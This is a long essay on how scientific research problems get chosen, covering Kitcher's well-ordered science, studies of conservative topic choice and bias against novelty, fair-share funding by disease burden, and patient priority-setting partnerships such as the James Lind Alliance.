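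In *One Goal for All the Sciences?*, Sarah Tietz reaches a similar position on unification. After giving up the idea of one complete theory, Kitcher still thought that scientists should find as much unity as they can. Tietz follows Ingo Brigandt in recommending only as much as a problem requires. Her main example is the origin of new structures such as feathers. Natural selection acts on variation that already exists, so it can't by itself explain how feathers became possible. Biologists also need fossils, ecology and the study of how embryos develop. They could have ignored the origin of feathers, but their interest in it didn't determine which fields would help explain it.

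Interests also influence which arrows people notice. Kitcher's example is research on dominance among primates, which before the 1970s concentrated on aggression between males. As more women entered the field, they showed that males who seemed subordinate could father many offspring by befriending females. This discovery depended on who was doing the research, although the males' success did not.

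The intermediate view provides no way to rank the starting points. Nothing about livers or stars determines how much a society should care about each, and a significance graph contains no weights. Kitcher considered whether values are objective too, so that there is a correct way to trade knowledge against health, or the present against the future. He found it hard to separate what is good for people from what they would prefer on reflection, and couldn't see how to add up the good of different people, though he allowed that someone else might. His own proposal, well-ordered science, sets priorities through an imagined public deliberation.

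Jeremy Simon thought Kitcher had given the community too much power. In *The Proper Ends of Science*, Simon (2006) agreed that significance depends on context, but worried that a social upheaval could make a laboratory's experiment stop being science. He also thought that a standard based on wide approval would exclude people like Galileo, and proposed that a question is significant if it interests even one person. Magnus answers that research can lose its importance and still be science, as the syphilis data show. Simon's proposal would count a lone pioneer's question as significant, but it would also count the number of grains in a pile of sand if one person wanted to know it, so it can't help a funder choose between them.

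### Who could judge

If importance is objective, a better judge of research is simply a more accurate one. A machine that understood physics more deeply than physicists do could rank its open questions better than they can, without knowing anything about physicists. Its ranking would be hard to check, since nobody has an independent list of what matters, and people would have to wait to see whether answering the questions it ranked highest explained a lot. Even an accurate ranking might not settle what to study. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, argues that knowing the facts about what we ought to do still leaves open what to do.

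On the intermediate view, importance depends on both facts about the world and human interests. An outsider could be more accurate than anyone in the field about whether a drug is likely to reverse scarring, or whether pea plants can reveal how heredity works. But that skill gives the outsider no special knowledge of whether fibrosis deserves the money. Peltz supplied the interest in fibrosis, and Co-Scientist guessed at some of the drugs that might reverse it.

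If importance depends entirely on interests, an outside judge has to learn those interests. Chenhao Tan (2025), in *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists*, argues that people can't delegate choices about what matters because such choices depend on human values, and notes that a tree doesn't prioritise climate research. Dependence on human values isn't enough to establish that conclusion. A doctor can learn what matters to a patient without sharing the illness, and a system trained on what people have written has a great deal of evidence about what they want, though mostly about people who write. Tan also argues that a machine can't be held accountable for its choices, which is an objection to its authority rather than its skill. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, also deny that learning people's values would give a machine authority, because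 they think communities partly form their values by deliberating.

A judge who tried to learn people's interests would also find that they change. Kitcher warned that any measure of the value of knowledge reflects current ideas of significance, and that discoveries change those ideas, so people may later judge the same research by a different measure. Curiosity is especially changeable. Magnus notes that what students become curious about can depend on the order in which a teacher presents the material, or on whether the class is before or after lunch. People who pursue research out of curiosity may have no settled preference for an outsider to discover, and a system that described the options to them would influence which ones they wanted.

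## How well do scientists choose problems when left to themselves?

Research taste may be partly skill at guessing which questions will produce useful results, and scientists' publications are a record of their guesses. Sociologists and economists have used that record to study problem choice, mostly in biomedicine, where databases label papers with the chemicals and genes they concern. The scientists in these studies needed grants, jobs and publications, so they weren't entirely free, but nobody told most of them which molecule to study. They tended to choose topics close to what they already knew and to what other scientists were studying, though it is harder to show that this was a mistake.

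### Familiar chemicals and new ones

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, analysed nearly 6.5 million abstracts from MEDLINE, an index of medical papers. They built a network linking chemicals that appeared in the same abstract. By 2008 it contained about 181,000 chemicals and 85 million links. Of the links that papers made between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% repeated existing ones, 12.4% joined two known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8% brought in a chemical that was new to the network.

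These shares hardly changed over the period, even though the number of unexplored pairs of known chemicals for every explored one rose from 22 in 1983 to 188 in 2008. Most of the unexplored pairs are probably not worth studying, but such a large increase in choice still made surprisingly little difference.

Foster and his co-authors also compared how many citations different kinds of paper received in their first three years. The last column below shows how often each kind of project would have to succeed to earn as many citations per attempt as conservative projects, assuming four in five conservative projects succeed.

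| Kind of paper | Mean citations | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Only repeats known links | 8.38 | 80% |
| Joins known chemicals for the first time | 11.00 | 61% |
| Introduces a new chemical | 12.90 | 52% |

Foster and colleagues doubted that risky projects succeed often enough to justify the risk, and concluded that scientists who want citations should usually choose safer ones. Yet winners of 137 scientific prizes had introduced new chemicals more often than other scientists. The hope of exceptional recognition may explain why scientists take as many risks as they do.

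A weakness of this evidence is that nobody could observe the failure rate, because failed projects seldom produce a paper. If each link is one project, and conservative projects succeed 80% of the time and novel ones 20%, then six published repeats for every novel link would come from only one and a half times as many attempts at repeats as at novel links. Scientists would be much more adventurous than the literature suggests, and this would lose them citations. Judging how cautious scientists are, and whether they are too cautious, therefore requires knowing the failure rate. The "repeat" category is also broad enough to include a paper that overturned what everyone believed about two familiar chemicals.

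The same group then studied whole fields. *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues, 2015) modelled science as a series of experiments that gradually uncover a network of this kind. The group inferred scientists' usual strategy from three decades of biomedical papers and compared it with thousands of alternatives on a supercomputer, according to UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015). Scientists concentrated on well-studied molecules and their neighbours, and did so more as a field aged. This works in a young field, where many experiments find something, but in older fields the efficient strategies involved taking more risks and looking for more distant connections.

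"Efficient" here means uncovering the network in few experiments, which isn't the same as finding the relationships that matter most. The comparison also doesn't show what causes the conservatism. According to a summary from the Oxford Internet Institute, patents showed similar conservatism, so academic careers probably aren't the whole explanation.

### The same few genes

Attention is easier to compare with importance for genes, because some experiments scan the whole genome rather than genes that researchers chose. Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, combined 36 sources of data on human protein-coding genes and found that 5% of the genes accounted for half of the publications. The 16% of genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 still accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. *Functionally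 Enigmatic Genes*, a 2014 paper on the brain, reported that more than a third of genes had almost no literature.

Popular genes tend to matter more. The most studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least studied to have one of two signs of importance: people tolerate damage to the gene poorly, or large genetic surveys have tied it to a trait or disease. But the most studied genes received about 13 times as much attention. These ratios measure different things, and nobody knows how much attention an important gene should get, so the gap at best suggests that popular genes are overstudied.

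Better evidence comes from the features that predict how much attention a gene gets. Stoeger and colleagues could predict a gene's publication count fairly well from 15 physical and biological features, such as its length and how much of its product cells make, which affect how easily older methods could detect it. They then used such features, and the date when biologists first studied the equivalent gene in other species, to predict how much the National Institutes of Health spent on each gene. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.70 with actual spending, where 1 would be a perfect match. Adding more than 3,000 features describing known links to disease raised the correlation only to 0.73, and the disease links alone gave 0.43. Spending therefore followed convenience and history more closely than medical relevance. Even grants meant for exploratory research showed the same imbalance.

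Scientists often find neglected genes in their experiments but don't pursue them. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* found that the loss occurs when researchers summarise and write up their results. The genes turn up as hits in genome-wide experiments, but researchers highlight familiar ones instead. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* found the same pattern early in the pandemic, although it was too soon to know which of the ignored genes would prove important.

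Individual scientists have good reason to behave this way. Following up one candidate gene can take months or years, and *Improving Reproducibility and Candidate Selection in Transcriptomics Using Meta-analysis* warns that a wrong choice can be especially damaging to the career of whoever gets the project.

### How reviewers receive new ideas

Scientists have more reason for caution when the people who judge their work don't reward novelty. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, followed the citations of 1,056,936 papers published in 2001 across all disciplines. They called a paper novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to unlikely combinations. They found that highly novel papers brought large gains to science but were recognized late. In the first few years these papers were less likely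 to be among the most cited, and they typically appeared in less prestigious journals than expected. A committee that judged applicants by their recent citations would therefore underrate the scientists who wrote these papers.

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in a real grant competition at an American medical school. Each of 142 researchers evaluated 15 randomly assigned proposals from a pool of 150, with everyone's names hidden. Scores rose with novelty at first but fell for the most novel proposals. Evaluators also gave lower scores to work close to their own specialty, by up to 1.1 points on a ten-point scale, perhaps because they could see more of its flaws.

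Random assignment makes the result about specialties convincing. The result about novelty is less certain, because the experimenters couldn't make a proposal more novel and leave everything else the same. Boudreau and colleagues accepted that highly novel proposals might really be worse on average. If they aren't worse, the low scores do lasting harm, since applicants abandon between a third and a half of the projects that funders reject.

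Novel work may fare better at journals than in grant review. Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, examined submissions to 49 journals and found that editors accepted the more novel ones more often. *Higher novelty longer handling process* (Information Matters, 2022) describes a study of 700,000 publications in which novel papers took longer to handle, but a delay is much less serious than a rejection. The case that reviewers punish novelty is therefore stronger for grants than for papers, though the best experiment on grants took place at a single school.

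### Ten scientists and two methods

Scientists who all judge their options correctly can still make a poor choice together. Kitcher explained how in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), and the philosopher Michael Strevens developed the idea in 2003. Suppose ten scientists want to solve a problem, and each has to work on method A or method B. Either method fails if fewer than five people work on it. With five or more, A has a 0.6 chance of success and B has a 0.3 chance.

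If everyone works on A, the chance of solving the problem is 0.6. If they split evenly and the methods fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, so the chance of a solution is 0.72. Moving five people from A to B raises the chance of a solution by 12 percentage points because the second five add nothing to A.

Now suppose that each successful method earns one unit of credit, which the people who worked on it share equally.

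| People on A and B | Expected credit for each person on A | Expected credit for each person on B | Chance of a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| 6 and 4 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 10 and 0 | 0.06 | – | 0.60 |

If the ten people are split evenly between A and B, anyone on B can raise their expected credit from 0.06 to 0.10 by moving to A. The four left on B can no longer succeed, so they move too. With all ten on A, each expects 0.06, so the people who moved are no better off than before, and nobody gains by going back alone. Every move was sensible, but the group's chance of a solution has fallen. A funder could prevent this by making success with B worth at least two-thirds more credit than success with A, because a person on B would then expect at least 0.10.

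The drift depends on the five-person minimum. If one person could achieve the full 0.3 chance with B, and extra people added nothing to either method, someone who left a crowded A would have a 0.3 chance of credit instead of 0.06. Others would follow until seven people were on A and three on B, and the group would have its 0.72 chance without anyone planning it. Kitcher concluded from cases like this one that scientists who want credit can divide the work better than scientists who simply back the method most likely to succeed, because the second group would all choose A.

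Strevens defended the priority rule, the custom of giving nearly all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first, arguing that a second discovery of the same thing adds little. The rule can also spread effort, because a person who joins a crowded race has little chance of winning. But it wouldn't keep people on B in the original example. Suppose only the first success earns credit and, if both methods work, each is equally likely to be first. With people split evenly between the methods, each person on B would have an expected credit of only 0.042, and even more reason to leave.

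Neglected genes seem closer to the case where a problem needs a minimum number of researchers. A biologist who works on one alone may lack the chemical reagents, animal studies and colleagues that make a popular gene easy to work on, so five biologists might succeed where one would not.

Scientists can also herd by copying whatever seems to be working. *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) reports on 16 competitions in which groups of data scientists tried to improve statistical models. The researchers varied how efficiently information could travel within a group. Groups with less efficient networks consistently found better solutions, probably because their members didn't all start improving the same early answer. Laboratories might all start from the same answer if they consulted the same AI system. In a simulation described in *Scientific discovery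 in a model-centric framework*, a community with several kinds of researcher reached the truth quickly as long as it included some mavericks. But the programmers decided how the mavericks would search, so the result depends on how closely the simulated mavericks resemble real ones.

### What happens when the pressure eases

If career pressure makes scientists cautious, those with secure funding should take more risks. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, supports selected biologists for many years and asks for only a broad outline of their plans. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso (2011) tracked 73 of its appointees until 2006, according to MIT News, and compared them with groups that included 393 early-career prize winners funded by the National Institutes of Health. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they estimated that Hughes funding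 led to 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations and 35% more flops, meaning papers that were cited less than the scientist's own least-cited earlier work.

The blog Nintil suggests that the 96% figure may be too high. The institute chose its scientists for their promise, and before their appointment they already averaged 2.28 times as many top papers as the prize winners. By the end of their careers, the unadjusted ratio had risen only to 2.65. The scientists' greater ability could explain many of their extra hits, but it wouldn't obviously explain their extra flops. People who take more risks would be expected to have more of both. Azoulay himself is unsure whether the approach would work beyond a small elite.

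Eminent scientists can also influence what others choose to study. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin looked at the fields of 452 leading life scientists who had died while still active. After a scientist died, their collaborators published less in the field, while outsiders published about 8% more. The outsiders drew on different literature, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. People with good ideas for these fields seem to have stayed out of them while the leading scientist was alive.

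### In defence of caution

Daniele Fanelli of Stanford University objected in Inside Science's *Is Science Getting Less Risky?* (2015) that observational data can't show whether scientists are conservative because of their incentives or for good scientific reasons. A chemist who expects most untested pairs to do nothing will test few of them, whatever the tenure committee wants. Caution also keeps people from spending years on bad ideas, as it did for the physicists who ignored Rayleigh's hydrogen experiment.

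John Ioannidis, also at Stanford, told Inside Science that synthesis and gradual progress can matter more than disruption. But he also criticized the present system, calling it "almost a joke" that the National Institutes of Health asks reviewers to score innovation, because truly innovative work rarely survives review by a panel of 30 established scientists.

Researchers also disagree about how to measure novelty. Foster's group looked for new pairs of chemicals and Wang's for new pairs of cited journals, while *Density, asymmetry and citation dynamics in scientific literature* (2025) compares the meaning of the texts. An unusual pair of journals may only show that an author works in two fields. *The field factor*, a 2026 paper on research by firms, distinguishes the breadth of new combinations from the intellectual distance between the things combined. It predicts that industry could increase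 the first while reducing the second, so whether a field seemed to be becoming more novel would depend on the measure used.

Brian Uzzi and colleagues found in 2013 that the papers with the highest impact combined unusual pairings of earlier work with conventional ones. More novelty is therefore not always better, and a funder who picked only the strangest proposals would miss many of those papers.

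Most of these studies also use citations to measure how good a choice was. Citations reflect what other scientists found useful, so if a whole field overlooks something, the mistake won't show up in them.

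## Should scientists or the public decide what gets studied?

Scientists left to themselves crowd into familiar topics, but that doesn't show anyone else would choose better. The classic arguments for letting scientists decide come from Polanyi and Vannevar Bush, an engineer who directed American research during the Second World War. Both had watched governments direct science, and neither wanted that to become normal.

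### The case for self-government

In November 1944 President Roosevelt asked Bush how the country could use the lessons of wartime research in peacetime. Bush (1945), in *Science—the Endless Frontier*, answered that the government should pay for basic research in universities and let scientists choose their own subjects. He argued that nobody can predict which basic research will be useful, but some of it certainly will be, so a country should support a lot of it. Many leaders of the radar work had been studying the atomic nucleus before the war, and Bush expected progress against cancer and heart disease to come from equally unrelated subjects.

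Vannevar Bush didn't want scientists to decide everything. He thought private funders would neglect military research, public health, housing and agriculture, and he credited government coordination with getting penicillin to the troops in time. His proposed agency would answer to the President and Congress for its programme, while universities controlled the staff, methods and scope of their research. Congress created the National Science Foundation roughly along these lines in 1950.

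Polanyi imagined a group of people trying to finish a giant jigsaw puzzle quickly. If they divide the pieces and work separately, hardly any of each person's pieces will fit together. If they work in sight of one another, each can respond whenever somebody else fits a piece, and the puzzle comes together quickly although nobody is in charge. If a supervisor told everyone what to do, the group could act only on what that one person saw. Scientists coordinate in the same way by reading one another's results, so Polanyi concluded that central direction would bring science almost to a standstill.

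He thought scientists could also guide how money is divided among fields. No scientist understands more than a tiny part of science, but each can judge the neighbouring fields, and these overlapping judgements form a chain from astronomy to medicine. Funders can therefore follow scientific opinion, moving money from fields where it produces little good work to fields where it produces more.

In 1945 British officials asked the Royal Society for lists of neglected subjects, to correct for fashion in university appointments. Polanyi helped write the list for chemistry and found it vague and trivial, and the universities seem to have ignored the lists. He preferred Manchester's practice of giving its chair of physics to the most distinguished person it could attract. This had brought in specialists in spectroscopy, radioactivity, X-ray crystallography and cosmic rays, each a rare subject at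 the time.

One unsuccessful committee is weak evidence against planning in general, and so is Polanyi's other main example. In January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell told a BBC audience that they couldn't think of any technical use for relativity, and the atomic bomb followed within months. Einstein couldn't have planned for that, but the physicists who built the bomb were working on a government-directed project.

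The jigsaw argument also assumes that everyone makes the best contribution they can. Researchers don't do that when they pass over promising genes because a familiar one is safer for their careers. AI could weaken another of Polanyi's premises. A system that drew on most of the scientific literature might cover much more of the puzzle than any one scientist, though it still couldn't predict every use of a discovery. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes Polanyi's warnings about economic influence seriously but thinks his main conclusions should be more moderate.

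More importantly, Polanyi's helpers are all working on the same puzzle. A society that has to choose between studying liver disease and star formation has several puzzles, and skill at solving one doesn't show which should come first. Polanyi accepted that his republic of science gave the public no say, and the physicist David Goodstein was equally comfortable with this when he reviewed Kitcher's 2001 book for American Scientist. He wrote that some scientists have an instinct for the most important questions, and that the existing system tends to find and fund them. Even if he is right about their instinct, the public might want something other than what interests those scientists.

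### Well-ordered science

Kitcher wanted the public's interests to determine the research agenda without putting it to a popular vote. As the philosopher Henry Richardson explains in a review, Kitcher rejects both a science that answers only to its own standards and "vulgar democracy", meaning unconstrained majority rule by citizens who know little about the subject. His alternative, well-ordered science, is the agenda that informed people would choose if they deliberated with regard for one another. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, he imagined the deliberation in stages:

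1. People who represent the different viewpoints in a society begin with whatever they happen to want from science.
2. Scientists explain which questions are open, why specialists find them interesting and what practical benefits might follow. The representatives revise their preferences.
3. The representatives tell one another what they want and why. They revise their preferences again, because each cares about how the others' lives go.
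4. They decide how much they value the possible results, by agreement if they can and by a vote if they can't.
5. Experts estimate how likely each line of research is to produce those results, and an impartial arbiter uses the estimates to draw up possible agendas at different budgets.
6. The representatives choose a budget and an agenda, within moral limits on how scientists may do the research.

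Someone who wants only a cure for their own migraines might learn at the second stage that basic research on nerve cells is most likely to produce one. At the third, they might meet a person with liver fibrosis and decide that treating fibrosis should come first. Liver specialists would estimate the chance of finding a drug for fibrosis, but they wouldn't decide how much the drug was worth.

This deliberation doesn't have to take place. Kitcher was describing a standard for outcomes, and he didn't think citizens should vote on every grant. Science is well ordered if its agenda matches the one the deliberation would produce, however the actual agenda was chosen. Peer review could therefore meet the standard, and a referendum could fail it if nobody had read about the options.

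In *Science in a Democratic Society* (2011), Kitcher extended the imagined conversation to include all human points of view, not just those within one society. He also explained more fully how it could end. Ideally, everyone would judge the same plan best. Failing that, they would vote among the plans everyone could accept, or, if there were none, take an ordinary majority vote. According to a review of the book, he also widened well-ordered science beyond the choice of an agenda to include, for instance, how scientists certify a finding as something the public can rely on.

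The philosopher Dale Jamieson reviewed Kitcher's 2001 book in *Science's Social Responsibility*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, and complained that Kitcher uses a "Goldilocks strategy." Kitcher, he argued, sets up two extremes and rejects both, and so avoids the most plausible versions of each. The complaint seems fair. Under Bush's scheme, for example, elected politicians set the budget and can demand an account of how the agency spent it, so the scheme is neither vulgar democracy nor rule by scientists. Anyone who defends well-ordered science has to show what is wrong with an arrangement like that, and the best evidence comes from medical research.

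### A fair share for each disease

In *Biomedical Research, Neglected Diseases, and Well-Ordered Science* (2009), Reiss and Kitcher used the fair-share principle, which Kitcher had earlier proposed with James Flory. Under this principle, diseases that are about equally tractable should receive research money in proportion to the suffering they cause. If a respiratory infection causes twice as much suffering as a type of cancer, and scientists have equally promising approaches to both, the infection should get about twice as much money. Reiss and Kitcher considered this necessary for medical research to be well ordered.

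To compare suffering, researchers usually count disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. Reiss and Kitcher gave these figures for 2001:

| Condition | Burden (million DALYs) | Research spending ($ million) | Spending per DALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 46 | 288 | $6 |
| Tuberculosis | 35 | 378 | $11 |
| Cardiovascular disease | 148 | 9,402 | $63 |
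| Diabetes | 16 | 1,653 | $102 |
| All conditions | 1,470 | 105,900 | $72 |

At the average rate of $72 per DALY, malaria would have received about $3.3 billion, more than eleven times what it got.

Drug companies have a financial reason to avoid such diseases. Reiss and Kitcher used an estimate of $800 million for the cost of developing a drug, though they thought it might be too high. If ten million people desperately need a drug but can pay only $10 each, the company would take in $100 million, far less than that estimate.

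Most of the money for a drug like that has to come from somewhere else. Sleeping sickness, on Reiss and Kitcher's list of neglected diseases, killed an estimated 48,000 people in 2002. In June 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo registered acoziborole, a single-dose cure that the drug company Sanofi developed with a non-profit organisation. But *Funders Float 'Natural Selection' For Non-Profit Neglected Disease Drug Developers* (Anderson, 2026) reports that aid for global health is drying up and that funders are considering letting some non-profit developers of such drugs fail. Spending on neglected-disease research had already fallen to $4.17 billion in 2023, nearly $650 million below its 2018 peak, according to Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025).

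*Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden, and impact of US public funding withdrawal* (Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough recent comparison of research with disease burden. It measures research by papers rather than funding, and matches 8.6 million articles from 1999 to 2021 to 16 categories of disease. Cancer and neurological disorders accounted for a larger share of the research than of the disease burden, while the reverse was true of cardiovascular disease, respiratory infections and disorders of mothers and newborns.

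The mismatch fell by about half between 1999 and 2019 because the burden of infectious disease declined, while the share of research on each category hardly changed. Schmallenbach and colleagues calculated that the mismatch would have fallen just as much if the distribution of research had stayed exactly as it was in 1999, so the fall is not evidence that scientists were responding to need. Nor did research follow the burden after a delay of up to ten years.

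Scientists can change direction when they have to. COVID-19 raised the share of research on respiratory infections and tuberculosis from 3% in 2019 to at least 12% in each of the next two years. American public money supported 41% of the research on HIV and other sexually transmitted infections led from sub-Saharan Africa, and Schmallenbach and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped funding research led from abroad, the global mismatch would be about 25% larger after five years than if the funding continued.

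*Medical research responds better to disease burden and health shocks* is more encouraging. It reports that research became more than twice as responsive to countries' own disease burdens between 1990 and 2021, although infections and the diseases of mothers and newborns remained understudied. The global total could still stay lopsided even as each country paid more attention to its own diseases, because rich countries do so much of the research.

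### Is proportional funding fair?

These figures measure unfairness only if proportional funding is fair, which the philosopher Victoria Wang (2026) doubts in *On the Unfairness of the 'Fair-share Principle' for Health Research*. In 2019, back and neck pain caused 3.37% of the global disease burden, and malaria and tuberculosis together caused 3.8%. If the problems are equally tractable, they would get almost the same amount of money under the principle, although back pain is rarely fatal and malaria kills children. Joseph Millum proposes giving extra weight to the worst-off patients. That would increase funding for malaria research, but somebody would have to decide how much extra weight severity deserves.

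Cost is another difficulty. A line of research can be tractable but extremely expensive, so two diseases with equal burdens and equally good prospects might still not deserve equal funding. Even when costs are the same, proportional funding does the most good only under a particular assumption about returns. Suppose the benefit of research on a disease grows with the logarithm of its funding, so that every doubling of the money prevents the same fraction of the harm. The value of an extra dollar is then proportional to

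burden ÷ funding

A funder who wants to prevent as much suffering as possible should move money between diseases until this ratio is the same for all of them, which gives each disease its fair share. But suppose returns diminish more slowly, and the benefit grows with the square root of funding. The value of an extra dollar is then proportional to

burden ÷ √funding

Under this curve, a disease with twice the burden should get four times the money. Nobody knows which curve is more accurate, and the answer probably differs between diseases. So funding diseases in proportion to their burden is at best a rule of thumb for ideal deliberators who want to reduce suffering.

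Wang's main concern is that the burden figures assign each lost year to a disease, such as tuberculosis, and tend to leave out the bad housing or poverty behind it. A funder who divides the money by disease will therefore favour drugs and vaccines over research on living conditions, which might prevent several diseases at once. Reiss and Kitcher were aware of a similar bias in schemes that reward companies for new treatments. No company can patent keeping houses clean and dogs outside, for example, although this can reduce the spread of Chagas disease, a parasitic infection common in rural Latin America.

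Wang still thinks the principle, used as a starting point for discussion, would probably improve on present funding if the figures included social causes. This seems right, because the objections could justify giving malaria half its proportional share, or twice as much, but it's hard to see how they could justify less than a tenth of it.

### Objections to the ideal

Disease research is a favourable case for Kitcher because the mismatch is so large. It is much harder to know what ideal deliberators would want when a funder has to choose between a fibrosis trial and a telescope. To simulate their conversation, the funder would have to know how millions of people would change their minds if they learned things that most of them never will.

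Kitcher replies that such critics confuse an ideal with the means of reaching it, since people can know what they are aiming for without knowing how to get there. Larroulet Philippi, in *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem*, accepts this distinction but argues that well-ordered science fails to guide action for a more basic reason, which the distinction doesn't address. Kitcher's reply works for extreme cases. We don't need to imagine the whole conversation to doubt that people who cared about one another would have spent ten times as much per DALY on heart disease as on malaria, unless malaria research was far less promising. The reply helps little with the telescope, because the ideal deliberators might decide either way.

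A funder who knew what Kitcher's ideal deliberators would choose might still ask why their choice should matter. Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, argues that neither Kitcher's arguments nor the usual arguments for democracy justify judging science by this ideal. Democracy is valuable partly because real people get a say and can remove those who govern badly, and an imaginary conversation gives them neither power. Kitcher can answer that he was describing the common good, not proposing a form of government, but then he needs a separate argument that the common good is whatever these deliberators would endorse.

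The political theorist Mark Brown thinks the ideal relies too much on consensus. Disputes over research often involve lasting conflicts of interest or belief, such as those over embryos and animal experiments, and sympathetic listening may not resolve them. Kitcher does let his deliberators vote when they can't agree, but only after they have learned the facts and taken one another's needs seriously. People who lose a real dispute may never have had their needs considered in that way. They have good reason to be suspicious if an official tells them that they would have agreed under better conditions.

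Other critics think Kitcher pays too little attention to power. Longino observes that well-ordered science puts the agenda and the applications under public control, but not the methods. She argues elsewhere that values can also enter through background assumptions, and that a scientific community needs criticism from people with different outlooks to notice them. This is a problem for the second stage of Kitcher's procedure because the scientists who explain the options have already decided which ones are worth explaining. For example, primatologists who saw only fighting males couldn't have told the deliberators what else there was to study. Kitcher can agree that the scientists should be a diverse group, but his deliberators would still depend on whatever those scientists had noticed.

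In *Philosophy of Science after Feminism* (2010), Janet Kourany argued that sound social values, as well as sound standards of evidence, should govern every stage of research. A defender of Kitcher can ask who decides which values are sound. If the people affected decide through fair discussion, her proposal needs something like his. Commercial power is harder to fit into either scheme. *Commercialization and the limits of well-ordered science* argues that Kitcher's ideal is a poor guide to commercial science because he took too little account of how the organisation of research has changed. Even if the deliberators gave malaria its fair share of research, a drug company could still refuse to fund it.

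In *Politics and Expertise* (2021), Zeynep Pamuk focuses on institutions for the real world, where experts disagree and citizens have little time. One of her proposals is a science court, in which experts argue opposing sides of a disputed question before a jury of citizens. Jurors could hear experts challenge one another's assumptions, which Kitcher's representatives might never hear if all their tutors agreed. People need some standard to tell whether such a court has worked. An ideal could supply one, but a modest standard might be enough. We can judge whether the jurors understood the evidence, whether they heard from the people with most at stake, and whether anyone acted on their verdict, without knowing what perfect deliberators would have decided.

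## What happens when patients and the public set research priorities?

Kitcher's deliberators are imaginary, but patients in Britain do help rank research questions. The James Lind Alliance, a non-profit initiative that began in 2003, brings patients, carers and clinicians together in priority-setting partnerships. Each partnership agrees on the most important unanswered questions about a condition or an area of care, and usually publishes a top ten. *Reflections on the James Lind Alliance priority setting partnership in congenital heart disease* (Drury, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports 180 completed partnerships and an average cost of £60,000 to £80,000 each. The National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), a public funder, pays for the Alliance's central team, but each partnership must raise its own funding.

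### From 1,427 questions to one trial

Most partnerships go through the same steps, which the James Lind Alliance sets out in an outline and Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015), in *Patients', clinicians' and the research communities' priorities for treatment research*, describe in more detail:

1. Patients, carers and clinicians form a steering group, which decides what the partnership will cover.
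2. The group runs a survey in which people who have the condition, care for someone with it or treat it can say what they want research to answer. It also looks for gaps in the published evidence.
3. Usually with the help of an information specialist, the group merges similar questions. It removes any that recent systematic reviews, which collect and weigh all the studies on a question, have already answered.
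4. A second survey cuts the list to 30 questions or fewer.
5. At a workshop, small mixed groups discuss and rank what is left. Facilitators combine the rankings, reshuffle the groups and repeat the exercise, and then everyone agrees on a final ten.

The partnership on vitiligo, a condition that causes white patches on the skin, is a good example because it led to a large trial. *Future research into the treatment of vitiligo* (Eleftheriadou, Whitton and colleagues, 2011) reports that 461 people, about two-thirds of them patients, sent in 1,427 questions. The organisers discarded the 767 that weren't about treatment, added 58 from a clinical guideline and a systematic review, and merged the resulting 718 into 93. Then 230 people voted for up to three each, which cut the list to 23. In March 2010, 47 people met in London for a day and agreed on the top ten.

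The partnership's top-ranked vitiligo question concerned drugs that suppress the immune system. The fourth was whether ultraviolet light works better when combined with creams or ointments, and the eighth was whether it works better than steroid creams. The organisers shared the list with the NIHR, which invited research teams to compete for a contract to answer the two ultraviolet questions. *Home interventions and light therapy for the treatment of vitiligo* (Haines, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) describes the winning team's plan. The team included several people who had run the partnership, and it had already tested hand-held lamps in a pilot with 29 patients.

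The full trial randomly assigned 517 people to use a steroid ointment, a hand-held lamp or both at home. Thomas, Batchelor and colleagues (2021) reported in *Randomised controlled trial of topical corticosteroid and home‐based narrowband UVB* that after nine months, 17% of patients given the ointment judged their treatment a success, compared with 22% of those given the lamp and 27% of those given both. Using both was probably better than using the ointment alone, but the benefit disappeared once treatment stopped.

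This modest answer came eleven years after the workshop. Still, most earlier vitiligo trials had fewer than 50 participants, too few to settle much. The pilot suggests that the team might have wanted to run such a trial anyway, but the partnership gave the NIHR a reason to fund it.

### Do patients and researchers want different things?

Partnerships can help because researchers don't always study what patients care about. *Relation between agendas of the research community and the research consumer* (Tallon, Chard and Dieppe, 2000) compared existing research on osteoarthritis of the knee with the priorities of people who use it. Of the studies it found, 59% were about drugs and 26% about surgery. In its survey of research users, 24 of the 67 who replied put knee replacement first and 14 chose education and advice. Researchers hadn't ignored the most popular choice, since knee replacement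 is surgery, but they focused more on drugs than these priorities would suggest.

This result helped to inspire the James Lind Alliance, and Crowe and colleagues later tested it more widely. They classified the treatments in the priorities of the first 14 partnerships and in random samples of British trials from 2003 to 2012. These are the figures after a correction in Crowe and colleagues' erratum:

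| Type of treatment | Partnership priorities | Non-commercial trials | Commercial trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, vaccines and biologicals | 18% | 37% | 86% |
| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnostics | 23% | 31% | 11% |
| Everything else, including psychological and physical therapies, education, diet and social care | 59% | 32% | 3% |

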